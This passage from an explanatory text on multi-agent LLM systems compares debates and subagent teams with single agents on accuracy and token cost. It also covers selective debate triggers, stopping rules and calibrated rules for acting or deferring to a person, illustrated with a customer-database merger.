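With 1,000 tokens, one agent did about as well as a debate did with 5,000. At the larger budgets, the single agent had stopped improving and most of the teams had nearly caught up. The teams led at 100 tokens, but that means little because the models hardly reasoned at all with so few.

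Teams did better in some cases that the averages don't show. On the harder set of questions, with a 5,000-token limit, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 41.9% to 47.0%. But the budgets were only upper limits, and Gemini did not use them evenly. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced roughly twice as much visible reasoning when it worked as a sequence of agents as when it worked alone.

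Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with an argument like the one in the previous section, that messages can't add information to material everyone has already read. If Y is the right answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that agents write after reading C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

The mutual information I(Y; C) measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. An ideal reader of C therefore makes no more errors than an ideal reader of M.

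The argument depends on the single agent making full use of everything it reads. Real models overlook things in long contexts, and the part of C that a model does take in could hold more or less information than a good summary. The inequality doesn't determine which.

To see when a team of agents would catch up with a single agent, Tran and Kiela damaged the text that Qwen3-30B had to read. The agents working in sequence clearly beat the single agent when random tokens replaced 70% of the originals, and they also did better when a blank symbol hid 70% of the tokens. But when the damage consisted of irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. Irrelevant text is closer than random tokens to what an agent finds in a real database, so the test gives only weak support for splitting a long context between agents.

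A team of agents can lose a right answer it has already found. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, the single agent got 124 questions right that the sequence of agents got wrong, and the sequence got 72 right that the single agent got wrong. In 23 of the 124, the right answer appeared in the sequence's reasoning but not in its final answer. The same happened to the single agent in 9 of the 72.

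### Checking published gains

Many reports of successful teams compare a team with a single answer from one model. This credits the team with gains that a simple vote would also have produced, as the earlier example from Choi and colleagues showed. To see how common the problem is, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined the results of nine published studies covering 516 multi-agent configurations.

Five of the studies reported both a single answer and a baseline that drew several answers from one model. The multi-agent system beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these it did not beat the baseline with several answers. Across all comparisons with several samples or a shared budget, multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower than the baseline on average and did not beat it in 74% of cases.

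The audit's rule works even when the budgets aren't exactly equal. A team shows no gain if a baseline does at least as well while using no more of the chosen resource. It shows a gain only if it beats a baseline that used at least as much. By this rule, 356 configurations showed no gain, 51 showed a gain and 109 were undecided, usually because the team had beaten a baseline that used less of the resource.

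These figures come from nine chosen studies, so they can't show how often teams fail in general. Six of the nine were sceptical audits, and one study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. The average loss was smaller, at 1.2 points, in the two studies that enforced a shared budget.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a comparison with measured tokens, on 250 MMLU-Pro questions with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Tokens per question | Accuracy |
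|---|---|---|
| Vote of 16 separate answers | 13,982 | 58.1% |
| Debate of five agents over three rounds | 19,571 | 56.7% |

The difference could be chance, since the margin of error runs from 6.5 points worse for debate to 3.5 points better. But debate used 40% more tokens without any measurable benefit. In mixture-of-agents, models read several answers and write a combined one. This design scored 7.2 points lower than voting with the same number of tokens, a difference too large to be chance.

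The waste was much greater in the test with divided evidence described in the previous section. The debate used 23,604 tokens per question, while one agent with all the facts used 777 and was right far more often.

### Where to divide the work

Dividing a task can also save tokens, because an agent rereads all its earlier steps at each new one. Suppose a run has 30 steps and each adds one page to the context. A single agent rereads 0 + 1 + … + 29 = 435 pages. Three agents with ten steps each reread 45 pages apiece, or 135 in total. If the third agent also needs a one-page result from each of the other two at every step, it reads another 20 pages, which brings the total to 155.

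Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *When to Use Subagents* to decide where a planner should divide a task. They draw each step as a point, with arrows to the later steps that depend on it. A bridge edge is an arrow whose removal would split the drawing in two. They prove that dividing the work at a bridge edge never increases rereading. The proof assumes that the whole run is known in advance, but a real planner has to guess where the bridge edges will be.

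Their system, SAIGE, creates a subagent only where it predicts a bridge, and the subagent fetches earlier results as needed. The table compares it with a single agent and with TDAG, an older method that also splits tasks into subtasks. All three used DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The figures in brackets are millions of input and output tokens.

| Tasks | One agent | TDAG | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks | 76.7 (475 / 8) | 71.5 (542 / 13) | 75.5 (501 / 10) |
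| Writing a code repository | 48.7 (1,408 / 10) | 47.4 (1,562 / 15) | 49.2 (1,282 / 11) |
| Research reports | 51.5 (2,805 / 7) | 54.4 (3,895 / 23) | 55.2 (2,745 / 20) |
| Everyday tasks | 53.6 (189 / 2) | 59.9 (218 / 3) | 71.8 (185 / 3) |

Subagents helped with research and everyday tasks but not with coding, where SAIGE's main benefit was avoiding most of the loss. Two other multi-agent methods also did worse than a single agent on both coding benchmarks. The pattern was the same with GPT-5.6 Luna, except that SAIGE scored slightly lower than the single agent on both coding benchmarks and used more tokens.

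Yuan and colleagues examined the runs afterwards and found fewer bridges in the coding tasks, whose steps depended closely on one another. This agrees with the contrast Kim and colleagues found between financial analysis and crafting.

On research reports, SAIGE used 2% fewer input tokens than the single agent but nearly three times as many output tokens, which are usually more expensive, so it may not save money. It doesn't necessarily save time either, because the parent agent waits for each subagent to finish before continuing. In this design, the main benefit of a subagent is a shorter and cleaner context.

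On the everyday tasks, SAIGE's score rose from 62.5 with at most two agents to 71.8 with four, then fell to 64.0 with six, while input tokens nearly doubled between four and six. The tasks had 2.8 bridges on average, so they divided naturally into about four parts. With four agents, letting subagents create their own subagents lowered the score from 71.8 to 66.4. Yuan and colleagues report no margins of error for these scores, so the exact peak may be partly due to chance.

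Dividing a task in the wrong place can be worse than not dividing it. If SAIGE predicted a bridge where there was none, a subagent could wait for information that never arrived. Scores were more closely related to the share of predicted bridges that were real than to the share of real bridges that the system found. So a planner that is unsure whether two pieces of work are separate should probably keep them together.

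In the merger, reading the account records and reading the order histories are good jobs for separate subagents, because the planner needs only a short report from each. The copying is harder to split between agents, because a customer in one batch may be the same person as a customer in an earlier batch. An agent that handled only the later batch would have no record of the earlier customer.

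## When to start a debate, and when to end it

In most of the experiments so far, the agents debated every question, including those that one agent would have answered correctly alone. Selective debate tries to avoid this:

1. One agent answers alone.
2. The program computes an uncertainty signal from that answer and compares it with a threshold.
3. If the signal is below the threshold, the planner uses the answer as it stands. If not, the trigger fires and other agents join a debate.
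4. After the debate, a vote, a judge or the first agent settles the final answer.

If a single answer uses c tokens, a debate uses d more, and the trigger fires on a share t of the questions, the average is c + t × d tokens per question. Accuracy rises only if debates correct more answers than they make wrong. Many wrong answers would stay wrong after a debate, so a good trigger has to find the ones that a debate would correct.

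### Three kinds of trigger

An early version, DOWN (*Debate Only When Necessary*; Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025), starts a debate only when the model's confidence in its first answer is low. Confidence is the average probability of the answer's tokens. If confidence is at or below a threshold, set between 0.7 and 0.9, two more agents answer, and all three then revise after reading each other's answers and confidence scores. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories, GPT-4o-mini scored 55.8% with a single answer, 57.1% with DOWN, and 57.3% when it debated every question. DOWN made 1.8 model calls per question, compared with six when every question was debated.

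Some of DOWN's gains can't come from debate. With Llama-3.3-70B it averaged 1.02 calls per question, and since a debate adds five calls, it must have debated only about three of the 756 questions. But it answered about 11 more questions correctly (1.5 points) than the single-answer baseline. Its first answers probably differed from the baseline's for some other reason, such as the prompt.

*iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) looks for signs that a debate could correct an agent's error. The agent answers, argues against its own answer, and states its confidence in both positions. A small classifier then checks the stated confidence and 41 features of the text, such as hedging words, for those signs. The idea is that a debate can help an agent that hesitates between two positions, but seldom one that has a coherent argument for a wrong answer.

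The classifier's training labels recorded only whether each answer was right, not whether debate corrected it. Even so, the classifier tended to select errors that debate could correct. On medical questions, debate corrected 51% of all wrong answers but 88% of the wrong answers that iMAD sent to debate. The table shows accuracy with Gemini 2.0 Flash, with average tokens per question in brackets.

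| Questions | One answer | Vote of five | Debate every time | DOWN | iMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (MedQA) | 76.6% (653) | 77.3% (3,482) | 81.9% (4,034) | 79.2% (1,161) | 82.0% (1,300) |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.8% (764) | 88.2% (3,772) | 89.5% (3,348) | 88.3% (901) | 89.2% (1,010) |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 71.3% (618) | 74.5% (3,622) | 76.4% (3,446) | 72.6% (812) | 84.8% (1,025) |

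iMAD matched or nearly matched constant debate on the first two sets with about a third of the tokens. DOWN used slightly fewer tokens but missed more of the useful debates. It ran with a fixed threshold of 0.8, although its designers choose the threshold using labelled examples, so it might have done better with tuning.

The large gain on school mathematics may be misleading. The same model scored 88.4% alone on a variant of these problems in the LASE experiments described next, so 71.3% is surprisingly low. Fan and colleagues capped outputs at 512 tokens, which may have cut some first answers short and made them easy to repair.

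LASE, the method in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, uses the uncertainty of one agent, the leader, to decide when to start and end a debate. It checks only the tokens of the leader's final answer and starts a debate if any of them has a low probability or a high entropy. One helper then criticizes the solution, and the leader revises it. If the leader is still uncertain, a second helper offers hints, and after that a third gives expert advice. The helpers are not allowed to state an answer, and the debate ends as soon as the leader is confident.

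| Problems and model | One answer | Vote of seven | Debate every time | LASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.0% (700) | 86.4% (5,200) | 74.8% (11,800) | 87.2% (1,100) |
| MATH-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 73.0% (1,000) | 73.8% (7,300) | 73.8% (16,100) | 74.2% (1,800) |
| Hardest MATH problems, GPT-4.1-mini | 79.8% (1,600) | 84.7% (11,700) | 86.4% (29,100) | 86.6% (2,600) |

LASE was at least as accurate as the vote and used a fraction of the tokens. On MATH-500 it beat the vote by only two to four questions out of 500, so the token saving is the more convincing result. The scoring also looks odd, because GPT-4.1-mini did better on the hardest problems than on MATH-500, which mixes easy and hard ones. The prompt specified a plain number, but some MATH answers are formulas, so some of the apparent errors may be due to format.

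The choice of threshold made little difference to accuracy. With GPT-4.1-mini on MATH-500, a stricter threshold raised the share of problems sent to the helpers from 21% to 43% and the average token count from 1,800 to 3,100. Accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.1%.

### Debating everything or only the doubtful cases

*From Argument Components to Graphs* (Baba and Chudziak, 2026) compared the two policies on 2,407 pairs of statements from student essays. For each pair, a model estimated the probability that the first statement supports the second, attacks it, or is unrelated to it. In a debate, two agents each argued for one of the two most likely labels, and a stronger model judged. Macro F1 in the table is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels.

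| Pairs sent to debate | Number debated | Changed for the better | Changed for the worse | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.562 |
| Least certain 14% | 332 | 84 | 48 | 0.585 |
| All | 2,407 | 249 | 236 | 0.561 |

Debating the other 2,075 pairs corrected 165 labels and made 188 correct ones wrong (figures obtained by subtraction). When the first model was already fairly sure, a debater could still argue plausibly for the other label, which sometimes misled the judge.

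The evidence for the 14% policy is weaker than it appears in the table. Baba and Chudziak chose the threshold on the same pairs they tested it on, and they did not check whether the small margin over the best single agent was statistically significant. The best single agent was the judge's model working alone, which scored 0.578. Much of the gain may therefore come from passing hard cases to a stronger model.

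A small change in the threshold can also have a large effect. In their results, raising it from 70% to 75% confidence increased the share of pairs debated from 14% to 48%, presumably because the model's estimates cluster around a few values. Macro F1 fell to 0.571, but F1 weighted by label frequency rose from 0.672 to 0.680. The two scores moved in opposite directions because of the "attack" label, which had only 42 examples, so the better threshold depends on how much those cases matter.

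### Errors that never fire the trigger

A system that starts a debate only when an agent is unsure will miss the agent's confident errors. In the LASE experiments, answers with a confidence of at least 0.99 were right 85.5% of the time, so about one in seven of them was wrong but accepted without a debate.

Comparing several agents helps only if at least one of them doubts the answer or gives a different one, so a debate is less likely when the agents are more confident in a shared mistake. For example, if three agents in the merger have all read only the account records and confidently accept the email rule, neither a confidence trigger nor a disagreement trigger will start a debate.

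Forcing a debate in such cases may not help. The LASE paper argues that a confident model resists criticism, and that helpers running on the same model tend to share its blind spots and endorse its mistake. The planner needs a check that runs whether or not it is in doubt. For example, it could query the order histories before any step that is hard to undo, or have someone check a small random sample of the confident matches.

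### Debating only where the reasoning diverges

When agents do disagree, they often agree on most of the steps. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reasoning Diverges*, limit the debate to the first point of conflict. Their method, LMAD, works like this:

1. Three agents write out their reasoning, and the system splits each answer into a list of single claims.
2. If the final answers agree, the process stops. Otherwise, the system scans the lists from the beginning for the first conflict.
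3. The agents debate that claim for one round, seeing only the steps that led up to it.
4. The system writes a replacement claim with supporting quotations. It accepts the claim only if it still addresses the question and every quotation appears word for word in the source.
5. The agents reason afresh from the accepted claims, which they may not reopen. If the system rejects the replacement, it takes a majority vote.

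On one question, three agents had to name the paternal grandfather of Arthur Gore, 2nd Earl of Arran. All three correctly identified his father and his father's father, but two of them went back two more generations and named the wrong man, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong answer. They debated only the final deduction, and after one round all three gave the right name.

LMAD had the highest average accuracy with each of the ten models tested on four sets of questions that require several linked facts. Its lead over the best alternative ranged from 1.3 to 6.5 percentage points and averaged 2.9. It gained most consistently on MuSiQue, where questions link up to four facts, so an early mistake has more room to spread.

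The check on quotations seems important. Accuracy was 56.0% on questions where it rejected at least one replacement and 48.4% on questions where the system accepted every replacement. Gao and colleagues don't report token use, but repairing one conflict takes about 14 model calls, some of them short, while the ordinary debate in their comparison took nine and the vote took three. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra computation.

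In the merger, both agents accept that the databases share email addresses. They first disagree about whether a shared address identifies one customer, so they would debate only that claim, and each would have to quote a record. LMAD would never examine an earlier claim that both agents got wrong in the same way.

### Detecting agreement, swapped answers and deadlock

A debate can also go on after it has stopped being useful. *HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) detects this from the answers alone. Two models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, first answer separately. If they agree, the system stops. Otherwise they debate, and after each round the system compares their answers with those from the previous round.

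Let A and B be the two answers, with the first model's answer written first. A swap occurs when each model adopts the other's previous answer, and a deadlock when both keep their own. The program counts consecutive swaps and consecutive deadlocks separately, and resets a count when its pattern breaks. When either count reaches two, the debate ends:

- AB → BA → AB is two swaps.
- AB → AB → AB is two deadlocks.

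The debate also ends if the models agree or reach the maximum number of rounds. If it ends without agreement, additional agents vote on the question. Some answer from scratch, and the others read a summary of the debate first.

Across six sets of questions, HCP-MAD averaged 82.5% accuracy with 2,137 tokens per question. DOWN averaged 80.1% with 2,638 tokens, and an ordinary debate between copies of Qwen averaged 79.0% with 6,111. The table shows where HCP-MAD settled the MMLU questions.

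| Stage | Share of questions | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers agree | 80.1% | 92.2% | 980 |
| Debate reaches agreement | 14.3% | 64.3% | 5,695 |
| Additional agents vote | 5.6% | 62.2% | 6,736 |

Most of the reduction in token use comes from skipping the debate when the models agree at the start. When Liu and colleagues made the models debate those questions too, token use on MMLU doubled to 3,951, while accuracy rose only from 86.30% to 86.36%. Detecting swaps and deadlocks cut token use by 28% compared with debating without that rule, at about the same accuracy.

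Nearly half of all the errors on MMLU also occurred in the first stage. Only 8% of the early agreements were wrong, but four fifths of the questions ended in early agreement. The test with forced debate suggests that more discussion wouldn't have removed many of these shared errors.

The rule doesn't distinguish between reasons for a deadlock. If two agents have read the same material and neither will change its position, a vote may be a reasonable way to end the debate. In the merger, one agent has read the accounts and the other has read the order histories, so a deadlock suggests that the planner should look up a disputed record instead of adding more voters.

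### Acting only within an error limit

The triggers described so far use thresholds that perform well in tests but don't guarantee how often the system will be wrong. Two methods presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference are meant to provide such a guarantee. In both, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debate multiple-choice questions for four rounds and assign a probability to every option. The system averages the three models' probabilities, then either acts on an answer or passes the case to a person.

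In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) calibrate the combined probabilities using questions with known answers. Their method, Conformal Social Choice, gives each of these questions a score of 1 minus the probability assigned to the right answer. Suppose there are 99 calibration questions and the target is 95%. The system takes the 95th smallest score, say 0.80. For a new question, it keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.80 = 0.20.

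If the new question comes from the same mix as the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The right answer is on the list if the score falls among the lowest 95, which has at least a 95% chance of happening. Wang and colleagues therefore call the guarantee distribution-free. It holds however badly calibrated the agents are and needs only exchangeability, meaning that swapping old and new questions wouldn't change the statistics.

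The system acts if one option remains, sends a shortlist to a person if several remain, and requests a full review if none remain. With the 20% cutoff, it would act if the options had probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%, but would send the top two to a person if the probabilities were 70%, 25% and 5%.

The guarantee applies to the list of options, not to the system's actions. It allows the list to omit the correct option in 5% of all cases. If the system acts in only 20% of cases and all the omissions fall among them, a quarter of its actions are wrong. The guarantee also applies only to a debate round chosen in advance, but in the tests the system acted at the first round that left one option.

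In those tests, with a 95% target, it acted on 98.2% of mathematics questions, 6.2% of law questions, and about 63% of questions across all eight subjects. When it acted before the last round, it was right 90.0% to 96.8% of the time, depending on the subject. Stopping as soon as the agents agreed gave the right answer 67.9% to 94.9% of the time.

The method also flagged many agreements that were wrong. Of the 1,963 questions on which the agents first disagreed, 23.9% ended in a unanimous wrong answer. Across all questions, including those on which the agents agreed from the start, 586 had unanimous wrong answers after the last round. The method would have sent 81.9% of these to a person, along with 31.9% of the 3,434 unanimous right answers, so about 70% of the unanimous answers it sent would have been correct. In mathematics, where the agents were usually confident, it flagged only four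 of 35 unanimous errors.

A fixed rule of acting only above 95% probability did about as well, catching 79.4% of the unanimous errors and sending on 26.8% of the right answers. The more elaborate method adds the guarantee and the shortlist.

The second method limits wrong actions directly. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, describe each round of a debate by two numbers, the probability of the leading answer and its margin over the runner-up. The system finds the k most similar debates in its calibration data and computes a cautious estimate of the chance that the present answer is right:

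L = (share of the k answers that were right) − b − √(log(400) / 2k).

The allowance b covers differences between the present case and its neighbours, and the last term covers chance. The 400 comes from the settings used in the experiments. The system acts when L reaches 1 − α, and promises that the probability of acting wrongly is at most

β = δ + α + ε.

Here δ (set at 3%) is the chance that the statistical estimate fails, α is the risk that remains when the estimate is correct, and ε (set at 2%) covers information lost by reducing a debate to two numbers.

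Besides exchangeability, this guarantee requires that b is large enough and that the two numbers leave out no more than ε allows. If either of these last two assumptions sometimes fails, the probability that it fails is added to β. The paper offers tests that can show an assumption is false, but passing them doesn't prove that it holds.

| Questions | Promised limit on wrong actions | Error rate after the last round | Cases acted on | Right when acting | Wrong actions, share of all cases |
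|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 33% | 8% | 84.4% | 96.4% | 3.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 22% | 5% | 75.5% | 97.1% | 2.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 38% | 16% | 71.1% | 93.9% | 4.4% |
| LogiQA | 31% | 24% | 27.9% | 88.9% | 3.2% |
| GPQA | 77% | 28% | 53.3% | 82.5% | 9.4% |
| MuSR | 76% | 34% | 9.0% | 70.3% | 2.7% |

The observed error rates are low, but the promised limits are very loose. In every row, the limit is higher than the error rate the system would have had by acting on every answer after the last round. The paper reports that the method used only 9% to 12% of its error budget on the first four sets, but the procedure for setting the budget had a target of at most 10%.

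A strict limit would stop the system from acting at all. With k = 512, the largest value in the experiments, the chance term is about 0.08, so L can't exceed 0.92 even if all 512 similar answers were right. A 10% limit would require L to reach 0.95, which would take about 1,200 similar answers, all of them right, even if b were zero.

Tuned thresholds on a single score also did about as well as the method when they acted on the same share of cases, differing by at most 1.6 percentage points. The method's advantage is that a developer can state a limit in advance and get a rule from it.

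Both guarantees depend on the calibration questions resembling the later ones. "Distribution-free" means that the questions may follow any pattern, as long as it stays the same. If the tasks change after calibration, Conformal Social Choice no longer guarantees 95% coverage, and the right answer may be missing from the list much more often. The budgeted method no longer guarantees its limit on wrong actions, because similar-looking past debates may no longer be a guide to the current one. Its formula for failed assumptions doesn't quantify this loss. Replacing a model or changing the prompts could have the same effect.

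The company has no earlier mergers to calibrate on, but the job contains thousands of similar decisions about pairs of records. Someone could decide a few hundred randomly chosen pairs by hand and calibrate on those. But if the pairs all came from retail customers, neither guarantee would cover small firms with shared inboxes.

### Stopping rules for a planner

Most planning decisions come without calibration data, so the planner needs simpler rules. The first is to end the debate when the agents have no new evidence. The planner can ask them to cite a record, tool result or overlooked step in each message, and stop after a round in which nobody cites anything new. When agents repeatedly swap answers or deadlock, that is also a sign that the evidence has run out, but the planner has to compare answers to notice it. The citation rule also works for plans, which are rarely identical enough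 to compare.

A debate is also pointless once all the remaining answers lead to the same action. In the merger's invented figures, merging with a copy is better than merging without one or using the slower method whenever the email rule is between about 72% and 98% likely to be right. If one agent puts that probability at 80% and the other at 95%, the planner would merge with a copy either way. It should let the agents continue only if one of them might find something that moves the estimate outside that range.

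Finally, the planner should end the debate when the likely gain from another round doesn't justify the extra tokens and delay. Liu and colleagues express this trade-off as accuracy minus λ times the number of tokens used, where λ converts tokens into accuracy. For a plan, the value of the outcome should replace accuracy.

Suppose a round of debate in the merger is justified only if its expected value is more than 2, and that without debate the planner will merge with a copy. The rule has a 20% chance of being wrong, and exposing a wrong rule is worth 80. A first round with a 40% chance of exposing a wrong rule is worth 0.20 × 0.40 × 80 = 6.4. If it exposes nothing, the chance that the rule is wrong falls to 13%. A second round with a 20% chance of exposing a wrong rule is then worth about 2.1, barely above the threshold. If the second round also exposes nothing, the chance that the rule is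 wrong falls to 11%, and a third round with a 10% chance of exposing a wrong rule is worth only 0.9. The planner should hold the second round only if it trusts these estimates, and skip the third.

The planner can end the debate without adopting the majority's answer. If the agents have run out of evidence and the choice still matters, the planner can open more order histories or ask the employee. If there is no time for either, it can do the merge in a copy of the database and leave the old one in place.
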